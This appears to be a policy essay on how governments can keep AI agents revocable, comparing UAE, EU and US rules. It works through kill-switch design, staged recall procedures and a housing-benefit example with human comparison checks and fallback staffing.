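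The UAE government has not published a rule for deciding which tasks an AI agent may take. Le Fil IA's *L'IA à base d'agents dans l'administration entre dans le dur* (2026) reports that officials held a workshop in August 2026 to begin work on one. UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) describes systems that "make decisions and carry out authorised tasks" but does not list the tasks. The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) reports that officials will keep judgement over consequential matters, which leaves open who decides what is consequential. ADGM Academy, a training body in Abu Dhabi, runs a course in which officials sort the steps of a service into automated, assisted and human-only, but the course creates no binding rules.

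The UAE has been more specific about individual requests. Under a design guide published in August, agents should get the user's consent before acting, hand the full file to an employee when something goes wrong, and give the user a chance to object, the state news agency reported in Al Bayan. In November, the Cabinet also added a section on buying AI to the federal financial rules, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). AI systems and human reviewers will continuously audit the planned control tower, according to Faisal's *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (2026).

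| Rules | Right to revoke | Knowledge | Fallback | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Overseers can stop a system, and regulators can withdraw unlawful ones | Logs, monitoring, registration | Uncovered | Uncovered |
| M-25-21 | Agencies must stop non-compliant high-impact uses, unless waived | Testing, monitoring, inventory | A fail-safe where practicable, no staffing duty | Uncovered |
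| M-25-22 | Left to each contract | Notice of new features | Easier change of supplier, no staffing duty | Uncovered |
| UAE guidance | No published rule | Planned control tower, users' objections | Handover to staff, no staffing level | Uncovered |

Le Fil IA writes that no government has published a reliable method for separating tasks a system may carry out from those on which it may only advise. Canada at least attempts this, but it grades each system by the effects of its decisions, so an agency can pass while losing the staff who could replace the system.

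### What revocability costs

Spare staff are the largest expense, because an agency may have to keep most of its caseworkers to avoid a huge backlog if it stops using AI. Few finance ministries will pay for that, and they shouldn't for low-stakes work such as sorting incoming post, where a failure only delays letters.

Making a delegation easy to revoke also discourages people from investing in it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies AI agents that operate people's private accounts on digital platforms. In its model, users and suppliers put too little effort into the agents if the platform can shut them out at will, but suppliers neglect risks to others if the platform can never refuse access. Zhang and Xu would protect an agent's access for as long as it meets conditions that outsiders can verify. A ministry could similarly promise a supplier five years of work unless the system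 fails a published test. However, the numbers in the paper's simulations are only illustrative, and a ministry has reasons to end a contract that a platform does not, such as a change of government after an election.

A switch that turns off AI systems can itself be attacked or misused. The UAE's new platform will route its agents through what Gulf News describes as a single secure point of access. Officials could use this gateway to stop a faulty agent everywhere at once, but an intruder who took control of it might stop half the government. An incumbent could also misuse a switch, for instance by shutting down a system that selects tax returns for audit just before it reaches a party donor's return.

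Separating the power to stop a system from the power to change it reduces this danger. One senior official might be able to pause a system for 30 days, while a longer pause, a restart with new instructions or any retraining would need a second body's consent. A pause should also be tolerable for the people it affects. If a benefits system stops, for example, existing payments should continue. This also makes the power to pause less useful to an attacker.

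### When recall should be slow

Making a system harder to recall is justified when officials would gain from misusing the power to recall it, outsiders can check the system's work, and people can tolerate a fault for some time. Assigning cases to judges is a good candidate. Since 2018, Poland's justice ministry has run the software that draws judges at random, and campaigners had to go to court to learn how it worked. A minister who could quietly adjust the draw could choose the judge in a case against the government, while a fault that made workloads slightly uneven for a few months would do much less harm.

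Delegation can be slow to revoke and still be revocable. Sweden amends its constitution by passing the same text twice by simple majority, with a general election in between. Suppose a similar rule governs the recall of an AI system, and the public loses 10 units a year from the system's drift. If the procedure takes four years, the public loses 40 units and then regains its power. If recall instead requires several parties to agree unanimously, and one of them benefits from the drift, the losses continue for as long as that party refuses, reaching 200 units after twenty years.

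Sharing the recall procedure among branches makes it harder for one leader to capture. An independent commission might propose a change, the legislature vote on it, and a court check that both followed the rules. Each needs a deadline, after which the proposal moves on without it. Otherwise any of them could block recall by doing nothing, much as the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals court by withholding its consent.

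The fallback has to remain available for as long as it takes to revoke the delegation. If revocation takes four years and the only people who can do the work without the AI retire in the third, no one will be left to take it over.

### One benefits system

Suppose a regional agency decides 1,200 housing-benefit claims a day. It used to have 120 caseworkers, who decided ten each. Now an AI system approves 840 claims by itself and passes the other 360, which it would refuse or cannot resolve, to 36 caseworkers. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, describes the most likely harm, which is that such a system marks a valid application as suspicious or incomplete and help arrives late.

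The most valuable safeguard here would be to have people decide a random fifth of claims, or 240 a day, without seeing what the system would have done. Together with the cases the system still refers, this would require 53 caseworkers. That is 17 more than the agency would need without the safeguard, or about a fifth of the posts it had saved.

In return, it gets two parts of recall. The caseworkers stay in practice, and their decisions can be compared with the system's on 1,200 claims a week. If the two normally disagree on 3% of claims, that is 36 disagreements a week. An update that doubled the rate would raise the count to about 72, whereas at the normal rate chance alone would rarely push it past 50. A second caseworker would have to look at each disagreement, since the first may be wrong.

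If the system stopped, the 53 staff could handle 530 claims a day, leaving 670 undecided. The law could let the agency pay the simplest of these provisionally until it had hired more people. Over 60 working days, that would cover up to 40,200 claims. If one in ten proved ineligible, the agency would have paid about 4,000 people by mistake and spared about 36,000 eligible people the wait. The agency should expect to write off much of the loss, because Robodebt did its damage by chasing thousands of poor households for small debts. Switching the system off for a day each quarter would test whether the provisional payments go out.

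The next most important rule is that the system expires every three years unless the regional parliament renews it. Housing-benefit claimants have few lobbyists, while landlords who like fast approvals have several, so the claimants' allies may never assemble a majority to end the system, but they might manage to delay a renewal. Members would see the comparison figures and the switch-off results before voting, and a failed switch-off test would limit the renewal to one year. If no claims were still decided by hand, the parliament would have to renew the system regardless of the figures.

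The third device is a nightly copy of the system's records, sent to the regional auditor, which costs little and lets a claimant's lawyer reconstruct a decision years later. Separate credentials are also cheap and worth having, but the agency can already turn the system off. Its difficulty would be deciding claims without the system the next morning. A second supplier would help if the first went bankrupt. Requiring approval for new tasks would become much more important if somebody proposed using the same system to look for fraud, because a person wrongly accused of fraud loses far more than one who waits an extra week for a decision.
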